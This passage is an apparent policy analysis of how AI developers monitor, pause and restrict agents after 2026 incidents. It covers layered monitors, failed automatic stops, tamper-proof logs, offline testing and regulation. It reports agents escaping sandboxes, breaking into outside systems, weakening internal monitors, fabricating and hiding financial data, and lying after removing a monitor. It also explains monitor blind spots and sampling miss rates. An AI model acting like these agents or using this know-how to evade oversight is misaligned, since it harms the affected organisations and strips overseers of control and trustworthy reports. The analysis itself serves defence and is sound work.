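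Cancelling credentials is a separate step from pausing an agent, because the agent may leave behind access that still works. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents gained a foothold in a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, which agents could use to launch later attacks. Stopping that agent would not have removed the foothold. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which makes it harder for anyone to start new copies.

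### OpenAI's monitoring in August

OpenAI had no behaviour monitors running on the cybersecurity evaluations in which the Hugging Face breach began. The monitoring system it described on 18 August starts with activation classifiers, which check the model's internal activity as it produces each token. When a classifier detects a worrying pattern, automated investigators that use more computing power examine the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

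OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

This rightly requires the on-call staff to show that the message board was harmless before they could have let the run of 27 June continue. But the two periods together allow an hour, which starts only when the system detects something, and that may be some time after the agent acted.

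OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers (inference is the running of a model, as opposed to its training). A developer that uses 1,000 processors to run agents would need about 200 more to watch them, although the cost varies a lot between types of work. Escalation keeps the figure down. If a first check costs *a*, and a fraction *f* of the activity goes on to a second check that costs *b*, the total is

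*a* + *fb*

Suppose the detectors add 5% and the investigators cost one and a half times as much as the agent they examine. If the investigators see a tenth of the activity, the total is 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.5, or 20%. If they read everything, it is 155%. (Only the 20% comes from OpenAI.)

### The October version

By 29 October, OpenAI had four layers of automated checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The probes are the detectors from August. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even if that produces false alarms, and also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag.

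The random sample works well for estimating how much the probes miss, but it is unlikely to catch any one bad action. If each piece of activity has an independent 5% chance of selection, the sample catches at least one of *k* bad pieces with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 5% for one piece, about 50% for 14 and about 90% for 45.

OpenAI now monitors frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal use of Codex with the reviewer alone, without running the probes first. The reviewer checks the agent's recent reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. These checks are more thorough than the probes', but an agent can do a lot in one turn, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An agent taking one action every ten seconds could still take 180 actions in that time.

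The investigative agent can reconstruct events and run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work, the last layer compares the agent's transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. Diario TI reports that the monitoring now covers all internal Codex use.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the July breach. In the replay, an alert went out about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation. OpenAI had also improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so an unfamiliar kind of attack would be a harder test. The replay also can't show whether anyone would have acted on the alert.

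### 20 September

In September, someone had to respond to a real incident in which an internal research model reached an outside chatbot. The model was doing a search task in training, with access only to the offline web, when the filter on name lookups failed. ynet and Business Standard give the times of the events that followed. The table's last column assumes that an agent takes one action every ten seconds.

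| Minutes after outside contact | Event | Actions by one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent reaches the chatbot | 0 |
| About 15 | The monitoring system raises an alert | 90 |
| About 18 | A person acknowledges the alert | 108 |
| About 45 | The August rule would require a pause | 270 |
| About 168 | Staff stop the run by hand | About 1,000 |

Roughly 90% of these actions would have come after a person knew about the alert. The real agent did far less, sending 18 more questions to the chatbot after confirming that the connection worked. But at the hypothetical pace, 1,000 agents would take about a million actions before the stop. The 168 minutes are about a fifth of the time agents needed in July to spread across Hugging Face's clusters.

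The automatic stop was the second safeguard to fail. OpenAI said the run did not stop by itself as expected, and that this led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff may have assumed the alert was not serious because the run was still going. The confusion was probably also about authority, since someone unsure whether a run should stop will hesitate unless the rules plainly allow them to stop it. On 26 August, OpenAI had said it was writing clearer rules on who can stop a run. Less than four weeks later, either those rules were not clear enough or the people on call did not apply them.

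A developer could prevent this confusion by making a failed stop trigger its own alert. If a run were still active a minute after the automatic stop should have worked, the system would page the person on call with an instruction to stop it by hand. That person wouldn't have to decide whether the original alert was justified.

The monitoring also had a fault in how it rated severity. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that OpenAI found other agents that had reached outside services through name lookups, and that the system had not rated all of these cases as severely as expected. In some, the system treated an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking as a sign that it had not got out, even though its requests had left the isolated environment. A low rating can delay the response, because only OpenAI's highest-severity alerts page its security team immediately, according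 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). Severity should therefore depend on whether a request left the environment, regardless of what came back.

After stopping the run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". This counts against relying on better rewards alone, because a correct penalty may reduce a behaviour over the course of training without preventing the agent from doing it in the meantime.

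Frontier training resumed on 1 October, after network repairs and improvements to the monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. When OpenAI announced the pause, it made restarting conditional on closing the network gap and testing the system with further attacks. Those conditions were sensible, but the gap accounts for only the first 18 minutes in the table. The other 150 minutes passed because the stop didn't work and people weren't sure what to do about it, so a restart should also depend on evidence that the stop works.

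That evidence is fairly easy to get. The developer can plant a harmless violation in a live run, without warning the staff on call, and measure how long the agent keeps its tools. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 drills without a failure would indicate a failure rate below about 1%, and would take a month at ten a day. In October, the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents of this kind. The practices include testing and attacking control measures before relying on them, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

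### Pausing automatically or asking a person

An automatic pause at the moment of the alert would have stopped the agent in the table after 90 actions. The usual objection to automatic pauses is that most alerts are false. Suppose a developer runs ten million sessions, ten of which involve a serious violation. If the monitors catch all ten but also flag one in every 10,000 harmless sessions, they produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of alerts are real. People who confirm such alerts by hand will learn to assume they are false, much as Claude Code's users learn to accept its prompts.

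In practice, monitors may raise few enough alerts for people to examine them properly. *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI* (2026), from the Mexican regional site Entre Líneas, reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor watched tens of millions of internal coding sessions in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations, or roughly seven a day, produced moderate alerts for human review, and none reached the highest severity. The low number is reassuring only if the monitor missed little. The load has also grown since then. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, some of them unsuccessful attempts, according to an Axios report described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*.

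Whether to pause before asking depends on what the pause costs. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *h* the harm an agent would do while waiting for a person, and *c* the cost of a needless pause. Pausing first is better when

*ph* > (1 − *p*)*c*

If 1% of alerts are real, pausing on every alert is justified only when the harm from a real incident is more than 99 times the cost of a needless pause. Freezing one agent's tools for half an hour costs very little, so almost any break-in would be harmful enough to justify it. Stopping a training run that occupies thousands of processors is much more expensive, so the developer may reasonably want a person to check the alert first.

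The first serious alert should therefore trigger an automatic pause of one agent. The pause should extend to the whole run if network logs confirm that something got out, or if the agent may have shared what it found. In July, pausing one agent would have achieved little once its discoveries were on the message board. In every other case, the August rule is a reasonable fallback because it stops the run after 30 minutes unless somebody can explain the alert.

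OpenAI's monitor for its long-horizon model pauses the model first, then lets the user decide whether to continue, which is tolerable for a mild alert. But the user wants the task finished, so after a suspected escape someone else should decide, with the same approvals required for a new grant of access.

OpenAI says it aims for fully autonomous shutdown for the most severe problems, and the guidelines it published in September also recommend automatically pausing an affected run before it leads to harm. Stopping an agent quickly has risks too, because an agent halted while moving a database may leave half of it behind. A developer can reduce these risks by keeping new agents away from work that can't be safely interrupted.

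Even an instant pause can't prevent what the agent did before the alert. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, therefore recommends permission checks as well as monitoring. It argues that the problem in the sandbox escape it examined in July was that nothing could stop the chain of actions, not that detection was lacking. If it means the Hugging Face breach, detection was lacking too, because OpenAI's behaviour monitors were not running on those evaluations. Monitors are still needed to catch permitted actions that are harmful in combination.

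### Records an agent can't change

Investigations depend on logs, which a capable agent may be able to change. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters, where they would have been able to change ordinary logs. People can also destroy evidence by accident. When OpenAI rebuilt the package store in early July, it unintentionally wiped the agents' message board before the leaders of the response knew the board existed. Investigators should copy a compromised system before anyone repairs it.

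OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping tamper-proof transcripts, for example in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express. Such storage accepts new records but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted for a set period. The storage account should be separate from the systems the agent uses, so that gaining control of a research cluster doesn't also give the agent control of the records.

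A developer can also make missing records obvious by chaining them together. The logging system calculates a short fingerprint *h* for each record *r*, using the fingerprint of the one before:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *rᵢ*)

*H* is a function whose output changes unpredictably when its input changes. Someone who deletes or edits record 50 would have to recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change, and copies in write-once storage would expose the recalculation. The chain can't reveal actions that the system never recorded, so an agent should lose its tools as soon as its records stop arriving.

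The same rule should apply when a monitor stops reporting. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. OpenAI now plans to require a monitoring safety case for each category of work and to automatically terminate any work that falls short, Help Net Security reports. This applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to monitoring, because work stops when the monitor is missing.

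Long-lasting records also let a developer find what live monitoring missed. An OpenAI agent entered the portal of Australia's Medicare health scheme on 18 June. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found the intrusion 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times reports. A developer that deleted transcripts after a month would have found far fewer of these cases.

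### When reasoning becomes harder to read

Much of this monitoring relies on models writing down what they intend to do. One of six incident reports that OpenAI published on 16 September describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The instructions revealed the deception, which someone who saw only the final answer could easily have missed.

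Newer models may reveal less in their reasoning. When OpenAI launched Astra in September, it acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*. Training can make this worse. If a grader lowers the score whenever a model writes that it plans to cheat, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend that automated graders not see the model's step-by-step reasoning.

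That removes the direct pressure to hide bad behaviour, but some indirect pressure remains. If a developer trains away the bad behaviour its monitors find, it may end up keeping the models whose bad behaviour the monitors can't detect. The developer should therefore reserve some monitors for measurement only. Network logs also help, because they record what left the sandbox regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

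Lower monitorability also weakens the evidence for widening access. If monitors catch a fraction *q* of serious violations, a clean record of *n* independent sessions puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of violations at about

3/(*qn*)

With perfect monitors, 3,000 clean sessions give an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the violation rate. If the monitors catch only half of violations, the bound is one in 500, and the developer needs 6,000 clean sessions to get back to one in 1,000. A model that is harder to monitor than the last one should therefore spend longer at each stage, even if its record looks just as clean.

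## Costs, competition and enforcement

Keeping a model at each stage for longer takes more of its developer's time and money, but no public figure measures this separately. The best evidence is what Anthropic and OpenAI gave up in 2026, although most of the work involved served several purposes.

### Delays, engineers and reviewers

In early April, before any of the summer's disclosures, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. Anthropic says roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers left training work to help, and product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer. If all 150 engineers stayed for ten weeks, they did about 29 person-years of work. The effort gave Anthropic computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic by default, which a default-off policy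 needs. But it also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and retired old infrastructure, so only part of that work should be counted toward the policy.

Because of the July incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed human review.

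OpenAI writes that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. The pause followed an escape, so the loss was partly due to a restriction that failed. A developer that tests its barriers well enough to avoid such escapes would do more work beforehand but lose less to pauses later.

Anthropic then moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company wants the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical staff have already moved to this work, and more than 100 others will join them. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". The delay shows that a leading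 developer can accept losing six weeks, which is longer than the first two stages of the ladder would last if each took 20 days. It didn't result from withholding tools, however, since a model has none during pretraining.

Reviewers' time is harder to estimate, because neither company appears to have published how many hours its reviews take. Suppose research teams make 100 access requests a week and three reviewers each spend two hours on every request. The reviews would take 600 hours a week, the full working week of 15 people. A developer could reduce this by approving a standard sandbox once and letting teams reuse it without another review. A flaw in that sandbox would affect every team, so it deserves far more scrutiny than the six hours spent on a single request.

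There is also no good public measurement of what agents fail to learn from saved pages. Offline, an agent gets less practice with a page that has changed since yesterday, a login code that expires, or a seat that another customer books first. Simulated sites can include these events only if somebody thinks to add them. OpenAI sells agents, yet it says that training doesn't need the live internet, which suggests the loss is tolerable.

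A developer could measure how much performance an agent loses when it is trained without network access. It would train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, one on saved pages and the other with read-only access to listed sites, then compare them on live tasks that neither had seen. Without such a comparison, nobody can say with confidence how large that loss is.

### What a live test found

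Live access has the clearest benefit in testing, and the July exercise by the UK AI Security Institute shows both the benefit and the risk. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

OpenAI says that in the two incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, the model first reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed, and opened accounts with outside providers. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. That set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. An offline test couldn't have revealed these actions, because the services Sol used would have been unavailable.

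The agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of runs, though clearer instructions might have lowered that rate. The institute named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the open internet, and it considers this a possible cause.

The institute's security monitoring noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the exercise began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. A smaller test could have found the problem with less exposure. If each run independently has an 8.2% chance of an unsanctioned action, the chance of seeing at least one in *k* runs is

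1 − 0.918ᵏ

The chance of seeing at least one bad run reaches 95% at 35 runs, which would include about three bad runs on average instead of ten. That would be too few runs to estimate the rate well, but enough to show that something was wrong. Testers should therefore run live tests in small batches and read the logs from each batch before starting the next.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it risks |
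|---|---|---|
| **Live internet** | How an agent uses real services, including ones that nobody thought to simulate | Harm to people who never agreed to take part |
| **Simulated internet** | What an agent will do in rare or dangerous situations, over thousands of runs | False reassurance if the agent recognises the simulation or lacks an option that it would have online |
| **Narrow connection** | How an agent behaves with a few real sites or approved downloads | Misuse of a permitted service, and conclusions that don't hold on the open web |

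More limited network access might have met part of the institute's purpose. The agents could have requested tools by name, and a separate service could have fetched and checked each one. This would have been slower, and less like a real attack because human attackers can browse freely for ideas. But it would have given the agents no way to open accounts elsewhere.

When an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic now works with the testing partner to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. This is a good condition, provided the partner tests the stop mechanism before the evaluation begins.

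The type of connection a model has during testing also affects how its score should be interpreted. A model that scores below a capability threshold offline might have done better with downloaded tools. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that evaluators disclose a model's tool access along with their methods and resources. Without that information, approvers who receive a low offline score could easily be too confident that the model is below the threshold.

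Restrictions on outside testers can weaken evidence too. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe a stalemate in which developers limit access for fear of theft and evaluators lack the information they need. They propose matching security controls to each kind of access and ending access when the work is finished. Their risk ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements. They come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with support from Google.

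### When restrictions weaken security

A default-off rule can also make a developer or its customers less safe. Someone responding to a break-in may want an agent to search live logs, compare them with outside reports and block the attacker's address. Waiting a day for three approvals could let the attacker reach more machines. There appears to be no public count of how many defenders have lost time this way.

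Much defensive work doesn't need live access, however. OpenAI's red-team agents found the Brotli flaw while working on isolated copies of its systems. For emergencies, the developer could get a limited set of permissions approved in advance. An incident responder would activate them for a few hours, and the approvers would afterwards review what the agent did.

Slow approvals also tempt staff to bypass the process. An employee whose request is stuck might run the agent on a personal laptop or let it use their account. These workarounds would be hard to count because the people who use them have a reason to hide them. Employees can also run agents with weaker protections than intended by accident, and Anthropic is building controls to prevent this among its own staff. A developer should measure how long approvals take and look for agents running outside the approved systems. If approval times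 and the number of these agents rise together, slow approvals are probably part of the cause.

The best-documented danger is trusting an untested barrier. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the public internet during exercises that were supposed to be offline. One model broke into a real website because the exercise's fictional target had the same name. Anthropic's models had made a similar mistake in Irregular's exercises. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

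Such confidence is especially harmful if it leads staff to remove other safeguards. Suppose isolation makes contact with outside systems ten times less likely, but staff respond by running the model in a set-up where it is 100 times more likely to attack anything it reaches. The expected number of attacks would then rise tenfold. The factor of ten is invented, but 100 is about the difference OpenAI found in preliminary experiments with the software and instructions around a model.

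Anthropic now asks partners to have the model look for weaknesses in its sandbox before an evaluation. The model first examines the configuration, then tries to escape, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also wants testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. An instruction still applies if the barrier turns out to be open, but a model falsely told that it has no access may conclude that everything it finds is simulated.

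### Two developers and one restriction

A developer might accept all these burdens if it knew its competitors faced them too. The table shows a simple version of the choice for two developers, A and B. In each cell, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | **B restricts access** | **B does not** |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts access** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A does not** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

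If two competing developers, A and B, both restrict their agents' access, neither falls behind and both avoid most incidents. If only A restricts access, it falls behind and may still suffer when the public blames the whole industry for incidents caused by B's agents. Each developer therefore prefers to match the other's choice. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

Let *p* be the probability that B restricts. A does better by restricting when

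4*p* + (1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which gives *p* > ½

If the payoff for falling behind alone is 0 instead of 1, A needs to be more than two-thirds sure that B will also hold back. Better information can therefore change A's decision even without fines. An outside inspector, such as an embedded evaluator, could help just by confirming that B's training systems are offline.

Information isn't sufficient if getting ahead is valuable enough. Suppose a developer gets 5 instead of 3 when it is the only one that doesn't restrict its agents. The developers are then in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better without restrictions whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both restricted. A penalty worth more than 1 for leaving agents unrestricted would solve the problem in either version.

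Developers seem willing to accept the drawbacks of some restrictions even when competitors haven't agreed to do the same. In October, OpenAI moved frontier training offline and Anthropic moved its internal evaluations offline, apparently without an agreement. Both had just had embarrassing incidents, though, and might feel less pressure to continue after a year without another.

Anthropic seems less willing to accept a longer delay alone. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help improve future ones. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference fits a company that wants a stricter rule but fears falling behind. Amodei also argues that a single company can endanger the public by retreating from its voluntary commitments, because outsiders have no protection against its agents.

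### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would make it easier for developers to restrict models without falling behind competitors. They want limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, and society could change those limits as safety methods improve. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before a model crosses each agreed capability threshold. The test at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve.

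The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It builds on an essay Jakub Pachocki published eight days earlier, which gives a successor to today's reasoning monitors as an example of what developers might need before crossing a threshold. The essay doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

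Most of the criticism concerns perplexity, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI wants to use alongside other evaluations. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit than they are.

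Suppose two models read the same 1,000 words. One divides them into 1,300 tokens with an average log-perplexity of 0.80, and the other into 1,600 tokens with an average of 0.65. Multiplying gives a total of 1,040 for each, so they predict the passage equally well. A limit of 0.70 per token would still restrict only the second model. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy. Comparing the scores would also require a shared text that neither model had seen in training. InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

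Pachocki admits that perplexity misses some gains, and a more serious objection is that these gains are large. thezvi observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have done little to slow the development of agents in those years. thezvi still considers perplexity useful, and a METR employee, speaking personally, thinks it is a better measure than training compute.

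Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects developers to find ways to make perplexity look worse without losing the abilities they care about. He would rather limit developers' total compute or delay deployment. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity would be harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

The most relevant criticism for access decisions comes from a personal blog. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O’Shei (2026) argues that perplexity can't show what an agent will do when somebody gives it a credential. He would test in an isolated environment whether the agent stays within its permissions. OpenAI's monitorability test is closer to this than perplexity is, but a developer could pass it and still put a new agent online too early.

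A shared default-off rule would be a better first agreement than a perplexity limit because it would be much easier to check. An inspector can try to open a connection from inside a sandbox and see whether it fails, without comparing text datasets or knowing how capable the model is. The inspector would have to return without notice, since a developer could reopen the connection the next day. The inspector would also have to test the shared services.

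Amodei's proposals, published on the same day as Altman and Brockman's, rely on legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of internal training and use, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would run mandatory tests. The law could also block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits before its safeguards improved. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

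Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Donald Trump opposes broad restrictions and may clash with the new Democratic majority in Congress, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. A federal rule on agents' access is therefore unlikely soon.

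### What binds developers now

Existing rules reach some of the activities that a default-off policy covers, but mostly through plans, reports and audits.

| Rule | Training and internal use | Limits on agents' access | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** | Through each company's internal controls | No specific limit reported | Outside auditors, with no legal penalty |
| **EU AI Act and code of practice** | Covers the development of powerful models meant for the EU market; purely internal models are largely outside | No default-off rule; developers must reduce serious risks and secure the model | The European Commission, which can demand information and impose fines |
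| **California's SB 53** | Covers catastrophic risks from internal use | None; large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | The state attorney general; the emergency services office receives reports |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Similar to California's law | None; the law relies on published plans and incident reports | State officials, from January 2027 |

Trump and six companies signed the Accord on 29 September. He called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor could check whether a company was following its own rule to deny agents access by default, but nobody could sue the company under the Accord for abandoning that rule. The practices that NIST and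 the security agencies published in October are also voluntary. A directive on securing AI systems, also reported in October, would provide the missing enforcement only if it covers training runs and gives someone outside the company the right to inspect them.

The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following the voluntary code of practice, which asks them to assess risks throughout a model's life and suggests staged access as one safeguard. In the code, staged access means letting more users reach the model over time, whereas a default-off policy restricts the model's own access to networks and tools.

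California's law lets a large developer make its own access rule enforceable by putting it in its published framework. The developer must then follow the rule and publish a justification for any material change. A rule that appears only in a blog post or internal policy isn't enforceable in the same way. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements, so regulators can't assume that everything OpenAI promises there is a legal duty. Putting the offline rule in the framework OpenAI wrote to satisfy the law would make the commitment more credible to competitors and the public.

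The penalties are small, though. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Even the smallest of these companies takes in more than $1 million a day. In the two-developer game, such a fine would rarely change either developer's choice.

The law's definition of a serious incident also leaves gaps. It counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met either test. New York requires reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but neither deadline helps if a developer takes weeks to notice an incident.

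Illinois is the latest state to act, with SB 315. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes the Californian, New York and Illinois legislation as moving towards a common baseline. If so, Illinois is also more likely to require evidence about safety than to prescribe network settings. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants federal law to build on these state measures. Copying them into federal law would cover more developers, but would not by itself cut off any agent's network access.

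A regulator could close the gap by adding a short rule that requires developers to keep new, highly capable agents offline during training, record each exception and who approved it, and let inspectors test the barrier without warning. The law wouldn't need to specify the type of sandbox or the number of reviewers, because these may change faster than legislation.

### Models that anyone can run

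Even a binding duty on developers would not control what happens after they publish a model's weights. Someone who downloads the weights chooses the software around the model, so they can connect it to the internet, give it a company's credentials and delete any default settings. The original developer usually can't see this and can't withdraw the copy. OpenAI's *AI policy window* warns that advanced capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories".

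Publishing the weights of a capable agent should therefore count as granting it every kind of access at once. Evidence that the model behaves well in the developer's sandbox isn't enough, because other people won't have to use that sandbox. The developer should test the model as a hostile user could run it, with its refusals removed and a full set of tools. Under the EU Act, a developer of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks even if it publishes the weights, but that duty doesn't limit the access that people who download the weights can give the model.

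A company that runs someone else's open-weight model can still adopt the default-off rule, because it controls the accounts, the sandbox and the network. Its main disadvantage is that it may know less than the original developer about how the model was trained or has misbehaved. Starting the agent offline is therefore sensible even if the model is old and other companies already use it online.

Infrastructure providers could make restricted access the easy choice. A cloud company could offer machines for agents with outgoing connections closed by default, require customers to name each connection they want to open, and keep network logs where the agent can't change them. A site that distributes model weights could include a ready-made sandbox with the same settings. Customers could still choose to open every connection, but it wouldn't happen by default.

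Providers can also protect systems against agents that nobody has restricted. Code-hosting sites can search for exposed credentials and cancel them, which might have stopped the agents in July from using the 14 they found. A cloud company that receives a credible report of an attack can disconnect the customer's machines within minutes, even if the model's weights came from a developer in another country. Neither measure works against someone who runs the model on their own hardware and attacks a poorly protected target, so operators of exposed systems have to assume that some capable agents will always be online.
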